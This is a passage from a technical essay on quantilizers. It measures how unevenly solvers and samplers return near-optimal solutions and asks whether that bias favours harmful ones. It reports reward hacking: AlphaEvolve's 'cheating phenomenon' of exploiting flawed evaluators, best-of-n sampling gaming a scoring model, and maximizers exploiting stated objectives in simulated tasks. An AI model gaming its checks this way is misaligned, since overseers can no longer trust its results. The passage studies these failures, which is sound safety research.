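An engineer who knows all N good solutions to a problem can measure a sampler's oversampling factor ρ by running the sampler many times, counting how often each solution comes back, and dividing the largest share by 1/N. Physicists have done similar experiments for years under the name of fair sampling, using problems with several exactly tied optima, which a fair sampler should return equally often. Software engineers test programs that draw solutions of Boolean formulas. The measured unevenness ranges from undetectable to a ρ of roughly 385,000, and the worst case came from a program whose designers had tuned it with a uniformity test.

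### Quantum annealers

A quantum annealer represents each yes-or-no variable with a quantum bit. It starts in a state where every combination of values is equally likely, then gradually brings in the objective, so it tends to end in a combination with a good score. In *Exponentially Biased Ground-State Sampling of Quantum Annealing Machines with Transverse-Field Driving Hamiltonians*, Mandrà, Zhu and Katzgraber (2017) tested the D-Wave 2X annealer on problems with nominally 512 to 968 variables. They chose the coefficients so that the number of tied optima in each problem was 6, 12, 24 or a further doubling, and found these optima beforehand with a classical algorithm.

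The machine ran 100,000 times on each problem and returned some optima exponentially less often than others. In one comparison, its frequencies differed by more than a factor of 100, while two classical heuristics sampled the optima almost evenly. Annealing for ten times as long barely reduced the unevenness, and adding noise didn't help much either.

That factor of 100 compares the most common optimum with the rarest, whereas ρ compares it with a fair share. Suppose a problem has 96 optima. If one is 100 times as common as each of the others, its probability is 100/195 and ρ is 49. If one is instead 100 times rarer than each of the others, ρ is only 1.01. Exponentially rare optima therefore matter far more to someone who wants to find every solution than to a quantilizer.

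Hitomi and Ohzeki (2026), in *Optimization versus fair sampling in quantum annealing*, report figures that allow a conversion. They used a newer machine, the D-Wave Advantage, on a ring of variables in which each should differ from its neighbours and from whatever lies furthest away. They proved which solutions are optimal for every ring size. They compared the machine with simulated annealing, a classical method that makes random changes and, as it runs, accepts fewer of those that worsen the score.

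With 162 variables, the ring has two optima, and each is the other with every value reversed. The quantum annealer returned one of them in 91.9 per cent of its successful runs, so ρ was about 1.84, close to the maximum of 2. With 160 variables, there are 160 optima. The observed total variation distance from uniform was 0.317 for the quantum annealer and 0.136 for simulated annealing. With the same number of successful runs, a uniform sampler would show about 0.10 by chance in the quantum annealer's case and 0.13 in simulated annealing's. Simulated annealing was thus hard to tell from uniform, while the quantum annealer's true distance was probably above 0.2.

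A distance of δ limits ρ to at most 1 + δN, and it also sets a lower limit. Each undersampled optimum can lose at most 1/N of probability, so at least δN optima must be undersampled. That leaves at most (1−δ)N optima to share the excess, so ρ is at least 1/(1−δ). The lower limits in the table allow for chance.

| Sampler | Variables | Optima | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum annealer | 162 | 2 | 1.84 |
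| Simulated annealing | 162 | 2 | 1.02 |
| Quantum annealer | 160 | 160 | 1.3 to 52 |
| Simulated annealing | 160 | 160 | 1 to 23 |
| Quantum annealer | 83 | 166 | 1.2 to 51 |

On the ring of 83, the excess was spread over many optima, so ρ was probably much nearer the lower limit there.

Pausing partway through the anneal raised the quantum annealer's success rate on the ring of 83 from 42 to 86 per cent, but it also made the sampling less even, increasing the distance from uniform from 0.23 to 0.31. Simulated annealing reached an optimum on this ring only about 69 times in 3,000 runs, too few to tell much about how evenly it samples. It found 60 of the 166 optima, with a distance of 0.64, but 69 perfectly uniform draws would find about 57 optima and show much the same distance. Hitomi and Ohzeki also warn against reading much into the 0.64 figure.

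Some of the bias comes from the hardware. The objective is symmetric between the two optima of the 162-variable ring, so the bias toward one of them must come from the chip or from how the problem was laid out on it. Pelofske (2022), in *Mapping State Transition Susceptibility in Quantum Annealing*, placed hundreds of copies of three tiny problems across an Advantage chip, partly to average out such biases. The imbalance was then small for a problem with two mirror-image optima, but for a problem with eight optima, some still came up consistently more often than others.

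Even an ideal annealer would sample the optima unevenly. Maruyama and Ohzeki (2026), in *Interpretation of Unfair Sampling in Quantum Annealing by Node Centrality*, link the optima into a graph and predict that the annealer returns the more central ones more often. In the simplest case, two optima are linked if they differ in one variable, and each optimum's probability is the square of its entry in the leading eigenvector of the graph's adjacency matrix. If one optimum is linked to 99 others that have no links among themselves, this rule gives the central one a probability of 1/2, so ρ is 50.

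More annealing time can increase the bias. In one case with four optima in *Unfair Sampling of Quantum Annealing in Weighted Graph Bipartitioning Problems* (2026), the entropy of the distribution over the optima fell from 2 bits towards 1 as the annealing time grew. At an entropy of 1 bit, some optimum has a probability of at least 1/2, so ρ is at least 2. A larger penalty coefficient made the sampling more even but lowered the chance of reaching any optimum.

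### Simulated annealing and parallel tempering

Simulated annealing samples optima evenly if it runs for long enough, but people who want a quick answer stop it well before then. *Advantages of Unfair Quantum Ground-State Sampling* (2018) reports a test by Zhang, Wagenbreth and colleagues, who built about 2,000 problems with 504 variables and fewer than 500 optima each, and listed every optimum. They chose the length of the anneal to minimize the average time to find an optimum. For a fixed length, the probabilities of different optima could differ by orders of magnitude, although they converged when the anneal was very long. The median bias was mild, at 0.10 on a scale that nearly matches total variation distance.

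In *Fair sampling of ground-state configurations of binary optimization problems*, Zhu, Ochoa and Katzgraber (2019) came closer to uniform sampling with parallel tempering. This method runs many copies of the search at different temperatures, and copies at higher temperatures accept worse scores more readily. Copies at neighbouring temperatures sometimes swap places, which lets a copy stuck near one optimum escape and find another. Zhu and colleagues added cluster moves, which exchange a group of variables between two copies at the same temperature without changing their combined score.

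They tested problems with 128 to 1,152 variables on the D-Wave chip's layout and up to 1,024 on a square grid. For each problem, they divided the relative standard deviation of the optima's frequencies by the value expected from a uniform sampler, so a ratio of 1 means the unevenness is no more than chance would produce. Cluster moves brought the ratio closer to 1, especially on the larger problems. Sampling was less even when the optima differed in many variables, because the search took longer to move between them.

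The relative standard deviation of the sampling frequencies is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so it limits ρ to about 1 plus the standard deviation times √N, where N is the number of optima. If the relative standard deviation over 1,000 optima is 10 per cent, ρ could still be about 4, because one optimum might account for all the variation.

These tests also relied on a heuristic to find the optima. Zhu and colleagues required every optimum on their list to appear at least 50 times, which gives some confidence that the list is complete but doesn't prove it. If the search never reaches half of the optima, the frequencies of the other half can look perfectly even while the true ρ is 2.

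They also used their sampler to estimate the number of optima, by fixing variables in stages and multiplying the resulting ratios. On ten problems with between 10^27 and 10^40 optima, the estimates were within 5 per cent of the exact counts. A factory needs such counts to set its cut-off and calculate its bound, but the method does not guarantee their accuracy.

All of these experiments test fairness among solutions with the same score. A quantilizer with a uniform base also has to sample evenly across the different scores in the near-optimal set. At a fixed temperature T, a thermal sampler gives each schedule a probability proportional to e^(−finishing time/T). If finishing times in the near-optimal set differ by up to 20 minutes and T is 10 minutes, the fastest schedule is about 7.4 times as likely as the slowest, even if schedules with the same finishing time are equally likely.

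### Quantum circuits

General-purpose quantum computers often run the quantum approximate optimization algorithm (QAOA), which alternates between two operations. One shifts the phase of each solution's amplitude according to its score, and the other, called the mixer, moves amplitude between solutions. The probability of sampling a solution is the squared magnitude of its amplitude. The standard mixer acts on each variable separately, and *Grover-QAOA for 3-SAT* (2024) notes that it often leaves some solutions with exponentially small probabilities.

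A different mixer, based on Grover's search algorithm, in theory gives solutions with equal scores exactly equal probabilities after any number of rounds. As *Fair Sampling Error Analysis on NISQ Devices* (2021) explains, every feasible solution starts with the same amplitude. The scoring step then treats solutions with equal scores identically, and the mixer adds the same amount to every feasible solution's amplitude. If the score only records whether a schedule meets the cut-off, all the near-optimal schedules are therefore equally likely.

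*Grover-QAOA for 3-SAT* also finds a quadratic speed-up. The number of rounds grows roughly with the square root of the number of random draws a classical program would need, so q = 0.001 would take tens of rounds instead of around 1,000 draws. But the circuit must start with an equal mixture of all feasible solutions. For the factory, preparing that mixture means finding a way to draw a random feasible schedule, which was already the obstacle for rejection sampling. Noise on a real machine can also make the sampling uneven. The hardware test in *Sampling on NISQ Devices* (2021) used problems with fewer than seven qubits.

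### Quantilizers learned from demonstrations

Carey tested approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks, which he adapted so that each had a stated objective and a different measure of true performance. Maximizing the stated objective went wrong in every task.

| Task | Demonstrations | Stated objective | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish |
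| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

For each q, Carey kept the best fraction q of the human demonstrations, ranked by the stated objective, and trained a neural network to imitate them. The learned quantilizers had better true performance than the maximizers in all three tasks. Only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper was clearly better than imitation of all the demonstrations. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

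This is nearly the reverse of what the theory would suggest. Taylor's bound covers Video Pinball, where the hidden reward is only a penalty for time the ball spends between the bumpers, but not Hopper. The Video Pinball result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bound doesn't guarantee an improvement on imitation.

Carey names two sources of error. His quantilizers had only a sample of demonstrations from the base distribution, and the networks only approximated the distribution they were trained to reproduce. Both errors get worse as q falls. At q = 0.01, a quantilizer with 3,835 demonstrations has about 38 games to imitate, and one with 380 has about four. In Video Pinball the game score didn't clearly rise as q fell, even though the networks were trained on higher-scoring games. The networks were probably failing to imitate those games, whatever the merits of quantilizing.

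No one measured ρ in these experiments, and it could have been very large. A network chooses an action at every step, and its errors multiply over a game. If it exceeds the right probability by at most 1 per cent at each step, the ratio for a game of 1,000 steps can reach 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. This could happen even with a nearly perfect training score.

### How Barbarik tests a sampler

It takes far too many draws to compare frequencies when there are trillions of solutions, because almost none of them appears twice. Barbarik, a tester that Chakraborty and Meel (2019), in *On Testing of Uniform Samplers*, introduced, gets round this by making the sampler choose between two solutions at a time:

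1. It takes one solution from the sampler under test and another from a reference sampler that is supposed to be uniform.
2. It rewrites the formula so that only these two solutions remain, adding variables that give each the same number of copies.
3. It runs the sampler many times on the new formula and counts how often each of the two comes back.
4. It repeats this with new pairs and rejects the sampler if a pair is too lopsided.

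This is called conditional sampling because it examines which solution the sampler returns, given that it returns one of the two. Oversampled solutions tend to enter the test through the sampler, and undersampled ones through the reference. For example, if a sampler never returns half of the solutions, the reference will supply one of those solutions half the time. The sampler should then return its own solution every time, provided it treats the rewritten formula as it treated the original.

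The number of samples Barbarik needs depends on the chosen tolerances, not on the number of solutions. *On Testing of Samplers* (2020) compares its successor, Barbarik2, with a plain test that uses no conditioning. On one circuit formula, Barbarik2 needed 40,725 samples and the plain test would have needed 4.9 billion. On a formula with few solutions, the plain test required fewer samples, about 230 compared with 6,648 for Barbarik2.

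Chakraborty and Meel tried Barbarik on UniGen, which has a proven guarantee, and on QuickSampler and STS, which have none. Barbarik accepted UniGen as uniform and rejected the other two.

Passing this test does not guarantee as much as a quantilizer needs. Meel's *Distribution Testing and Probabilistic Programming* explains that a tester should usually accept a sampler if every solution's probability is close to its target, and usually reject it if the total variation distance from the target distribution is large. The tester may accept or reject a sampler that meets neither condition. *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (2023), which describes the next successor, Barbarik3, sets the closeness threshold at 0.05, the farness threshold at 0.9 and the permitted chance of error at 0.2.

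With those settings, the tester isn't guaranteed to reject a sampler at a distance of 0.89, which could return one schedule 89 per cent of the time. Its ρ would be about 890 for the factory's 1,000 near-optimal schedules and about 10^12 for 2^40 schedules. In practice the test would probably reject such a sampler, because that one schedule would appear in almost every comparison. A rejection doesn't necessarily mean that a quantilizer's bound on harm is much weaker, because the sampler might only be missing solutions, which raises ρ very little if they are few.

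### Counting repeats on real formulas

In *Testing Uniform Random Samplers*, Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues (2025) tested seven samplers without a reference sampler, using five statistical tests. Many of their formulas were feature models, which describe the options that can work together in a configurable program such as the Linux kernel, and others came from industry. Only UniGen3, the version of UniGen with the faster solver, passed all five tests.

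One of the tests counts repeats, meaning pairs of draws that return the same solution. Two independent draws agree with probability Σ S(x)². This is 1/N for a uniform sampler and can't exceed the largest S(x), which is ρ/N under a uniform target. So ρ is at least the expected number of repeats divided by the number a uniform sampler would give. Zeyen and colleagues chose the sample sizes so that a uniform sampler would give about 10. Dividing the highest observed count by 10 gives an approximate minimum for ρ on each sampler's worst formula:

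| Sampler | Median repeats | Most repeats | Approximate minimum for ρ on the worst formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniGen3 | 10 | 19 | No clear excess |
| KUS | 9 | 18 | No clear excess |
| Smarch | 10 | 21 | No clear excess |
| SPUR | 12 | 306 | 31 |
| STS | 6 | 1,055 | 105 |
| QuickSampler | 5 | 29,873 | 3,000 |
| CMSGen | 32 | 3,846,964 | 385,000 |

The conversion assumes independent draws, which is doubtful for some of these programs. A uniform sampler has the lowest possible Σ S(x)², so medians of 5 and 6 don't mean that QuickSampler and STS are exceptionally fair. Some samplers avoid repeating a solution within one call, and the tests requested 1,000 solutions per call. Other kinds of dependence could add repeats and make ρ look too high.

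CMSGen's result is the most worrying. Its designers adjusted the settings of an ordinary SAT solver until the output passed Barbarik's uniformity test, which makes passing weaker evidence that the sampler is uniform. On at least one formula, CMSGen still produced hundreds of thousands of times as many repeats as a uniform sampler would. Its median of 32 suggests a minimum ρ of only about 3, so an engineer who tried a few typical formulas could easily have missed the problem.

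SPUR failed even though it comes with a proof of uniformity and Barbarik uses it as a reference sampler. KUS is also exact in theory, yet it failed three of the five tests on the real formulas after passing all five on small random ones. Zeyen and colleagues point out that a proof covers the algorithm, but the program that implements it may contain mistakes. UniGen3 succeeded, but the researchers had removed every formula on which it was slow or needed a lot of memory.

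Their other tests compare simple properties of the sample with those of the full solution set. The most useful one checks how often each variable is true, extending a method from Plazar, Acher and colleagues. It detected uneven sampling in every sampler except UniGen3. But this test isn't enough on its own for a quantilizer. Suppose each variable is true in exactly half of the solutions. A sampler that picked at random between one solution and the solution with every variable flipped would have the right frequency for every variable, but its ρ would be N/2.

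### What a million draws cannot rule out

If the near-optimal set is small, an engineer can check the sampler by counting how often it returns each solution. If the factory draws 100,000 times from its 1,000 near-optimal schedules, a uniform sampler returns each schedule about 100 times, though the most frequent one may appear perhaps 130 times by chance. A schedule drawn at twice the uniform rate would appear about 200 times and stand out.

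This check stops working when the set is much larger than the number of draws. A solution with probability p has a (1−p)^n chance of not appearing in n draws. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so at 95 per cent confidence a given unseen solution may still have a probability of up to about 3/n, or three in a million after a million draws. If there are 2^40 near-optimal solutions, uniform sampling would give each a probability of about one in 1.1 trillion, so an unseen solution could still be oversampled by a factor of about 3 million.

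Nearly every solution in the sample appears only once, so the engineer would notice an oversampled one only if it came up again. A solution with probability 4.7/n, which corresponds to a ρ of about 5 million, still has a 5 per cent chance of appearing at most once. To bring the 3/n limit down to twice a fair share, she would need about 1.6 trillion draws, which would take 52 years at 1,000 draws a second.

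Counting repeats is much better at detecting bias spread over many solutions than bias towards a single one. A sampler confined to a random thousandth of the 2^40 solutions has a ρ of 1,000. In a million draws it would produce about 455 repeats, while a uniform sampler would usually produce none or one. A sampler that favours a single solution with a ρ of 3 million is harder to detect, although its ρ is 3,000 times as large.

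Barbarik can't reliably find that favourite either. It tests only solutions drawn from the sampler or the reference, and one that comes up three times in a million draws will rarely be among the few tested. An engineer who suspected a particular schedule could put it into a pair herself, but the quantilizer's bound is meant to cover harms that nobody suspects.

How much this matters depends on the worst possible damage and on how often the system acts. If no schedule can do more than 1,000 units of damage, an oversampled schedule that is chosen with a probability of three in a million adds at most 0.003 units to the expected damage of each decision. But suppose the damage has no known limit, the oversampled schedule is harmful, and the system draws a new schedule from the same 2^40 solutions every minute. An exact quantilizer would choose the harmful schedule about once in two million years,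 and the biased sampler would choose it about once every eight months.

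## Does solver bias fall on solutions that exploit errors in the model?

A solver can return some schedules much more often than others without doing extra harm, provided the schedules it oversamples are no more harmful than the rest. The limits based on ρ allow for the worst case, in which the most oversampled schedule is also the most harmful. A factory manager could reasonably object that a solver's search order takes no account of a cooling circuit that the model leaves out, so there is no reason to expect the solver to oversample harmful schedules. If the manager is right, a biased sampler causes the same expected damage as an exact quantilizer.

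### The independence argument

Let c̄ be the average hidden cost of the factory's N near-optimal schedules. It is 10 when 10 of the 1,000 schedules do 1,000 units of damage each. Suppose the hidden costs fall on the schedules at random, with every arrangement equally likely whatever the sampler prefers. Each schedule x then has an expected hidden cost of c̄, so the sampler's expected hidden cost is

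Σ S(x) · c̄ = c̄

because the probabilities S(x) add up to 1. Even a program that always returns the same schedule has an expected damage of 10, although its ρ is 1,000.

This is an average over the ways the harm could be arranged. The program that always returns the same schedule does no damage in 99 arrangements out of 100, and 1,000 units a day in the other one. The exact quantilizer's expected damage is 10 in every arrangement. For other samplers, the expected damage varies between arrangements with a standard deviation of σ · √(χ²/(N−1)), where σ is the standard deviation of the hidden cost over the near-optimal set and χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the exact quantilizer. For the solver that returns one schedule 5 per cent of the time, the standard deviation is about 5 units. Moderate bias therefore matters little if it is unrelated to harm.

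Without assuming independence, the expected hidden cost of any sampler that stays in the near-optimal set is

C(S) = C(Q) + r · √(χ² · Var_Q(c))

where r is the correlation, under the exact quantilizer, between a solution's hidden cost and the factor by which the sampler oversamples it. At r = 1 this equals the Cauchy-Schwarz limit for the chi-squared divergence. At r = 0 the bias has no effect, and if r is negative the biased sampler is safer than the exact quantilizer. For example, a heuristic that fills one machine before turning to the next might rarely produce a schedule with both at full load. If it returned each of the 10 harmful schedules at a tenth of the fair rate, the expected damage would fall from 10 to 1.

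But if hidden costs were scattered at random over all 1,000,000 feasible schedules, even a maximizer would have an expected damage of only 0.1, the same as the base distribution, and nobody would need a quantilizer. Anyone who uses one already suspects that high scores and hidden harm are correlated. The manager therefore has to defend the narrower claim that the solver's bias within the near-optimal set is unrelated to harm. There are several reasons to doubt this claim.

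### What a missing constraint does to the ranking

Let T* be the shortest finishing time of any schedule that does not overload the cooling circuit. Any schedule that finishes before T* must therefore overload the circuit. So if the model contains a schedule faster than T*, a solver that finds the model's true optimum always returns a harmful schedule.

Suppose 5 of the 10 harmful near-optimal schedules finish before T*. They are then the five fastest in the model, so a list of the best 20 includes all of them. A random pick from that list does at least 250 units of expected damage, compared with 10 for the exact quantilizer. The argument applies whenever enforcing the missing constraint would make the fastest schedule slower. If the fastest schedule respects the cooling circuit anyway, the argument gives no reason to expect harmful schedules at the top of the list.

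The search itself may add to this. Some heuristics build a schedule job by job and stop when the next job doesn't fit, so they may finish more often where the model lacks a constraint that would have stopped them. Other heuristics look for improvements near the best solution found so far. If that solution is a schedule that overloads the circuit, the pool can fill with similar schedules. This is one way that 8 schedules in a pool of 20 could be harmful when only 1 per cent of the near-optimal set is.

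Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Robust optimization* (2002) gives an engineering example of a requirement missing from a model. They designed a truss, a framework of thin bars, to be as rigid as possible under one planned load. The optimal design was useless in practice because a stray force one hundredth as large as the planned load could make its compliance (a measure of how far it gives way) 17 times greater. The objective covered only the planned load, so using material to resist stray forces would not have improved the design's score.

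They then required the truss to withstand small stray forces as well. Under the planned load, the new design's compliance was 1.002 times the optimum. Across all the loads they considered, it never exceeded 1.003, while the original design's exceeded 3,360. An almost equally good truss without the hidden weakness therefore existed, but the optimizer had returned the original design because its compliance under the planned load was about 0.2 per cent lower.

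### Overestimated scores

Errors in the objective can have a similar effect even if they are random. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that choosing the option with the highest estimated value leads to disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to come first if its estimate is too high. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero and their estimates have independent standard normal errors. The highest estimate is then too high by 0.85 on average.

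Real differences between the options weaken the effect, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler found an error in their simulation and replaced some of the paper's figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, although the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time.

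Marks (2013) points out in *The Satisficer's Curse* that the same overvaluation occurs when someone accepts any option whose estimate exceeds a positive threshold, not only when they choose the highest estimate. An exact quantilizer also has a threshold. Suppose the true finishing times of the factory's million schedules and the model's errors each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. On average, the schedule that looks fastest will take about 34 minutes longer than predicted, and a random pick from the 1,000 that look fastest will take about 24 minutes longer.

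The exact quantilizer is already subject to most of the curse, and a solver biased towards the top of the ranking can add at most about 10 minutes. If the solver's bias is unrelated to the score, or all the near-optimal schedules have the same score, this mechanism adds nothing. A commenter on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a LessWrong post on milder alternatives to maximizing, concedes that such methods still favour policies with upward errors "a little", but the effect is larger than that when q is 0.001 and the errors are this large.

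Smith and Winkler's remedy is hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that another paper proposed the same method at about the same time. In simple cases, the method pulls each estimate towards the average, and pulls the least reliable ones furthest. If all the estimates are equally reliable, their order doesn't change. The factory would then have a more realistic forecast of its finishing time, but its near-optimal set and its solver's preferences wouldn't change.

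Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study the curse across a whole distribution. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from a language model and keeps the one a scoring model rates highest. Increasing n puts more probability on the highest-scoring answers. They prove that, under conditions that best-of-n satisfies, the average true quality either keeps moving in one direction as n grows or reverses exactly once. The theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it also allows quality to keep improving.

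Suppose that true quality equals an answer's rank on a scale from 0 to 1, except that the top-ranked thousandth of answers are worthless. If we sample some answers and choose the top-ranked one, average quality rises from 0.5 with one answer to about 0.94 with 31, then falls to 0.37 with 1,000. An exact 0.001-quantilizer would draw only from the worthless answers. Selection here depends only on the score, but a solver can also favour solutions for reasons unrelated to it, so we can't use the theorem to determine the effect of a solver's bias.

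### Solutions at the edge of the constraints

A linear program has continuous variables, a linear objective and linear constraints. Its optimum is normally at a corner of the feasible region, where several constraints hold with no slack. If a coefficient in one of those constraints is slightly wrong, the solution can violate the true constraint, whereas a solution further inside the region has some slack to absorb the error.

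Ben-Tal and Nemirovski measured how much this matters in 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a standard test collection. They randomly changed coefficients that looked like measurements, such as 8.598819, by up to 0.01 per cent. In 13 of the 90 problems, CPLEX's original solution then broke at least one constraint by more than 50 per cent of the constraint's right-hand side. In a problem called PILOT4, errors of up to 0.1 per cent could make the solution break one constraint by as much as 450 per cent. This can happen when very large terms in a constraint nearly cancel, because a tiny percentage error in one of them is then large compared with what is left.

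They then required solutions to satisfy the constraints for all errors up to a given size. Protecting against errors of 0.1 per cent, ten times larger than in the first test, never worsened the objective by more than 1 per cent. As with the truss, the solver had returned a fragile solution even though sturdy ones existed close to the optimum.

Sturdiness sometimes requires a larger sacrifice in the objective. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also designed an antenna made of 40 rings, choosing a weight for each ring to minimize the signal picked up from unwanted directions. With exact weights, the optimal design had an unwanted signal of 0.018. With random errors of up to 0.1 per cent in the weights, the signal rose to between 97 and 536 in a sample of 100 trials. A sturdy design stayed near 0.065 with the same errors, but that is more than three times the optimal design's value with exact weights.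 A strict cut-off might therefore exclude the sturdy design from the near-optimal set.

These results all compare one optimal solution with one sturdy solution. They show that the optimum can be unusually fragile, but a quantilizer's user needs to know what fraction of near-optimal solutions are equally fragile. If nearly all of them are, sampling evenly from them won't help.

Uniform draws from a region with many dimensions can usually tolerate a tiny shift in its boundaries, which a solution at a corner can't, but they offer little protection against larger shifts. In a convex region with 1,000 dimensions, a copy shrunk by 1 per cent towards an interior point contains only 0.99^1000 of the volume, or about 0.004 per cent, so nearly every uniform draw lies within a narrow margin of some constraint. A copy shrunk by only 0.01 per cent contains about 90 per cent of the volume. How far a given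 percentage error in a coefficient shifts a boundary depends on the problem, as PILOT4 shows.

A pool of solutions close to the optimum may not help either. *Robust linear Optimization*, from the MOSEK solver's documentation, warns that a small adjustment sometimes can't repair a fragile solution, which then has to be completely reshaped. In those problems, solutions that differ only slightly from the optimum would share its weakness. A solver that fills its pool with them would oversample fragile solutions even if most of the near-optimal set were sturdy.

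### Numerical tolerances

Solvers that calculate with rounded decimal numbers have to accept small violations of the constraints, and a badly scaled model can turn these into large ones. Suppose x is the power sent to a machine and y is 1 if its cooling pump is running and 0 if it isn't. To ensure that the machine gets power only when the pump is on, the modellers write

x ≤ 1,000,000 · y

The coefficient is large so that the constraint never limits the power when the pump is on. By default, Gurobi treats a value within 0.00001 of a whole number as whole. If y is 0.00001, the solver treats the pump as off, but the constraint allows x to be up to 10. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives an example of the same constraint with y = 0.0000099999, which allows 9.999 units.

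Gurobi's solver "will not explicitly search for such solutions", according to its documentation, but an ordinary search can lead straight to them. Suppose running the pump costs 500. In the solver's relaxed problem, the lowest-cost way to send 9.999 units of power is to set y to 9.999/1,000,000. That value is within the tolerance, so the solver can accept it without further splitting. The pump then adds about 0.005 to the plan's cost instead of 500, so the plan ranks above an otherwise identical one that runs the pump.

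Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* calls this a "trickle flow" and describes a setting that makes the solver try harder to avoid "solutions that exploit integrality tolerances". The setting slows the solver slightly and doesn't always work. Tightening the tolerance reduces the leak without eliminating it. If the machine never uses more than 1,000 units of power, the modellers can reduce the coefficient from 1,000,000 to 1,000, which cuts the leak to 0.01. They can also state the rule directly as "if y = 0 then x = 0", which may be more accurate but often takes longer to solve.

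Users do run into the problem. In the forum post *Unexpected rouding errors*, a user with a coefficient of about 4,520 found flows of around 0.02 passing through switches that Gurobi reported as off. In *Binary variables which are not zero*, a user who optimizes energy networks got a value of 0.00000199 for a yes-or-no variable. The program multiplied this value by 13,000 for the next step but also used the rounded value of zero, and the two were inconsistent. Both leaks are small. These isolated reports confirm that solvers return such solutions in ordinary use, but they don't show how often.

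This is worse for a quantilizer than uneven sampling. If the base distribution covers only plans that satisfy the constraints exactly, a plan with a trickle flow has zero base probability, so the quantilizer's bound places no limit on the harm from returning it. The factory could widen the base distribution to include every plan the solver accepts, but it would then have to justify assuming low average harm for plans that power machines with the pumps off. UniGen avoids the problem on purely Boolean formulas, because its SAT solver works with exact true and false values.

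### AI search and faulty checkers

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for mathematical objects by having a language model rewrite programs. An evaluator, usually written by the user, scores each program, and the model rewrites the better ones in the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions.

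One kind of flaw came from checking a condition only at separate points when it must hold everywhere. If a function has to be positive between 0 and 1 and the evaluator checks it at 1,000 points, a function that dips below zero between those points passes. If the dips improve the score, the search is pushed towards them, much as a solver is pushed towards trickle flows. Tolerances also let through invalid solutions. In a problem about polygons with equal distances between certain vertices, the first version of the verifier accepted distances that were only approximately equal. Other loopholes came from using cheap, unreliable language models in the evaluation.

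AlphaEvolve's design could also let a single exploit spread through a set of high-scoring solutions. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most for finding constructions, each new program searches for an improvement on the best construction found so far. If that construction exploits the evaluator, later programs start from the exploit. A set of high-scoring solutions collected late in the run could then consist almost entirely of variations on that exploit, even if exploits were rare among all high-scoring constructions.

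Georgiev and colleagues don't say how often cheating occurred or what fraction of all high-scoring constructions would have been cheats. Their experience, like the empty-list program that passed verification, is good evidence that a strong search finds flaws in a checker, but weaker evidence about solver bias. AlphaEvolve was looking for the highest score, and a uniform draw from the high-scoring constructions might have found the same flaws. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a later paper using AlphaEvolve, leaves it to mathematicians to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics", but doesn't report a new case of cheating.

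### When exact sampling doesn't help

Bias matters less as harmful solutions become more common. If a fraction h of the near-optimal set is harmful, the exact quantilizer picks a harmful solution with probability h, and a biased sampler does so with probability at most ρh or 1, whichever is smaller. With h at 1 per cent, bias can multiply the risk by up to 100. With h at 50 per cent, bias can at most double the risk, and if every near-optimal solution is harmful, bias makes no difference to the risk.

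This can happen because q is too small. If the 100 fastest schedules in the factory's model are exactly the 100 that overload the cooling circuit, a 0.0001-quantilizer causes 1,000 units of damage on every draw. Raising q to 0.001 adds 900 harmless schedules and cuts the expected damage to 100. Uneven sampling then becomes a problem again, because a biased solver could return mostly the harmful schedules and undo that improvement. If q is too large, the set contains mostly mediocre schedules and the factory gains little over a random choice.

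In other cases, the problem is the objective. If a schedule can score well only by doing damage, any q small enough to give good scores also gives a high rate of harm. The bound still holds, but it is too large to be useful. Improving the sampler would not help, so the factory needs a better objective.

One variation on quantilizing chooses at random among solutions whose scores are within a given percentage of the best. Solver pools often have a setting for this. It keeps out mediocre schedules but makes harmful ones more likely to be chosen. Suppose the fastest schedule takes 450 minutes, the factory accepts anything within 1 per cent of that, and only five of the 1,000,000 schedules qualify, all of them harmful. Every draw then does damage, even if the sampling is uniform. The density ratio is 1,000,000/5, or 200,000, and the factory could not have chosen it in advance.

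### The missing measurement

Nobody seems to have measured r, the correlation between oversampling and hidden cost, for a real solver on a real problem. Fair-sampling experiments measured how often samplers return each solution, but those solutions had no hidden costs. The NETLIB, truss and antenna studies measured hidden costs only for single designs. Best-of-n sampling involves both a distribution and a hidden cost, but it doesn't use a solver.

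The experiment wouldn't be difficult for a problem of moderate size. A researcher could take a scheduling problem, delete one constraint, and list every near-optimal schedule of the reduced model. She would then run the solver many times with different seeds and count how often its schedules break the deleted constraint. If 1 per cent of the listed schedules break it, 10,000 uniform draws from the list would give about 100 violations, and chance would rarely take the number above 130. A solver that produced 200 violations in 10,000 runs would be doubling the risk. She wouldn't need to estimate ρ, because breaking the constraint is a single event and common enough to count.

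One such test would be weak evidence about solvers in general. The result probably depends on which constraint she deletes, since deleting one that never slows a schedule down gives harmful schedules no advantage in the ranking. She would have to repeat the test with many constraints and several solvers. Even then, she can delete only constraints that modellers wrote down, and the ones they forget may be different.

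## What can restore a guarantee when the sampler is biased?

Since nobody has measured whether solvers favour harmful schedules, a factory that wants a guarantee has to assume they might. If the factory can list every near-optimal schedule, or if a hashing-based sampler such as UniGen can handle the formula, the factory can remove most of the bias from the sampling itself. Otherwise it needs other information, such as the solver's probability of returning each schedule or a long record of what happened when people used the solver's schedules.

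### Clipping the favourites

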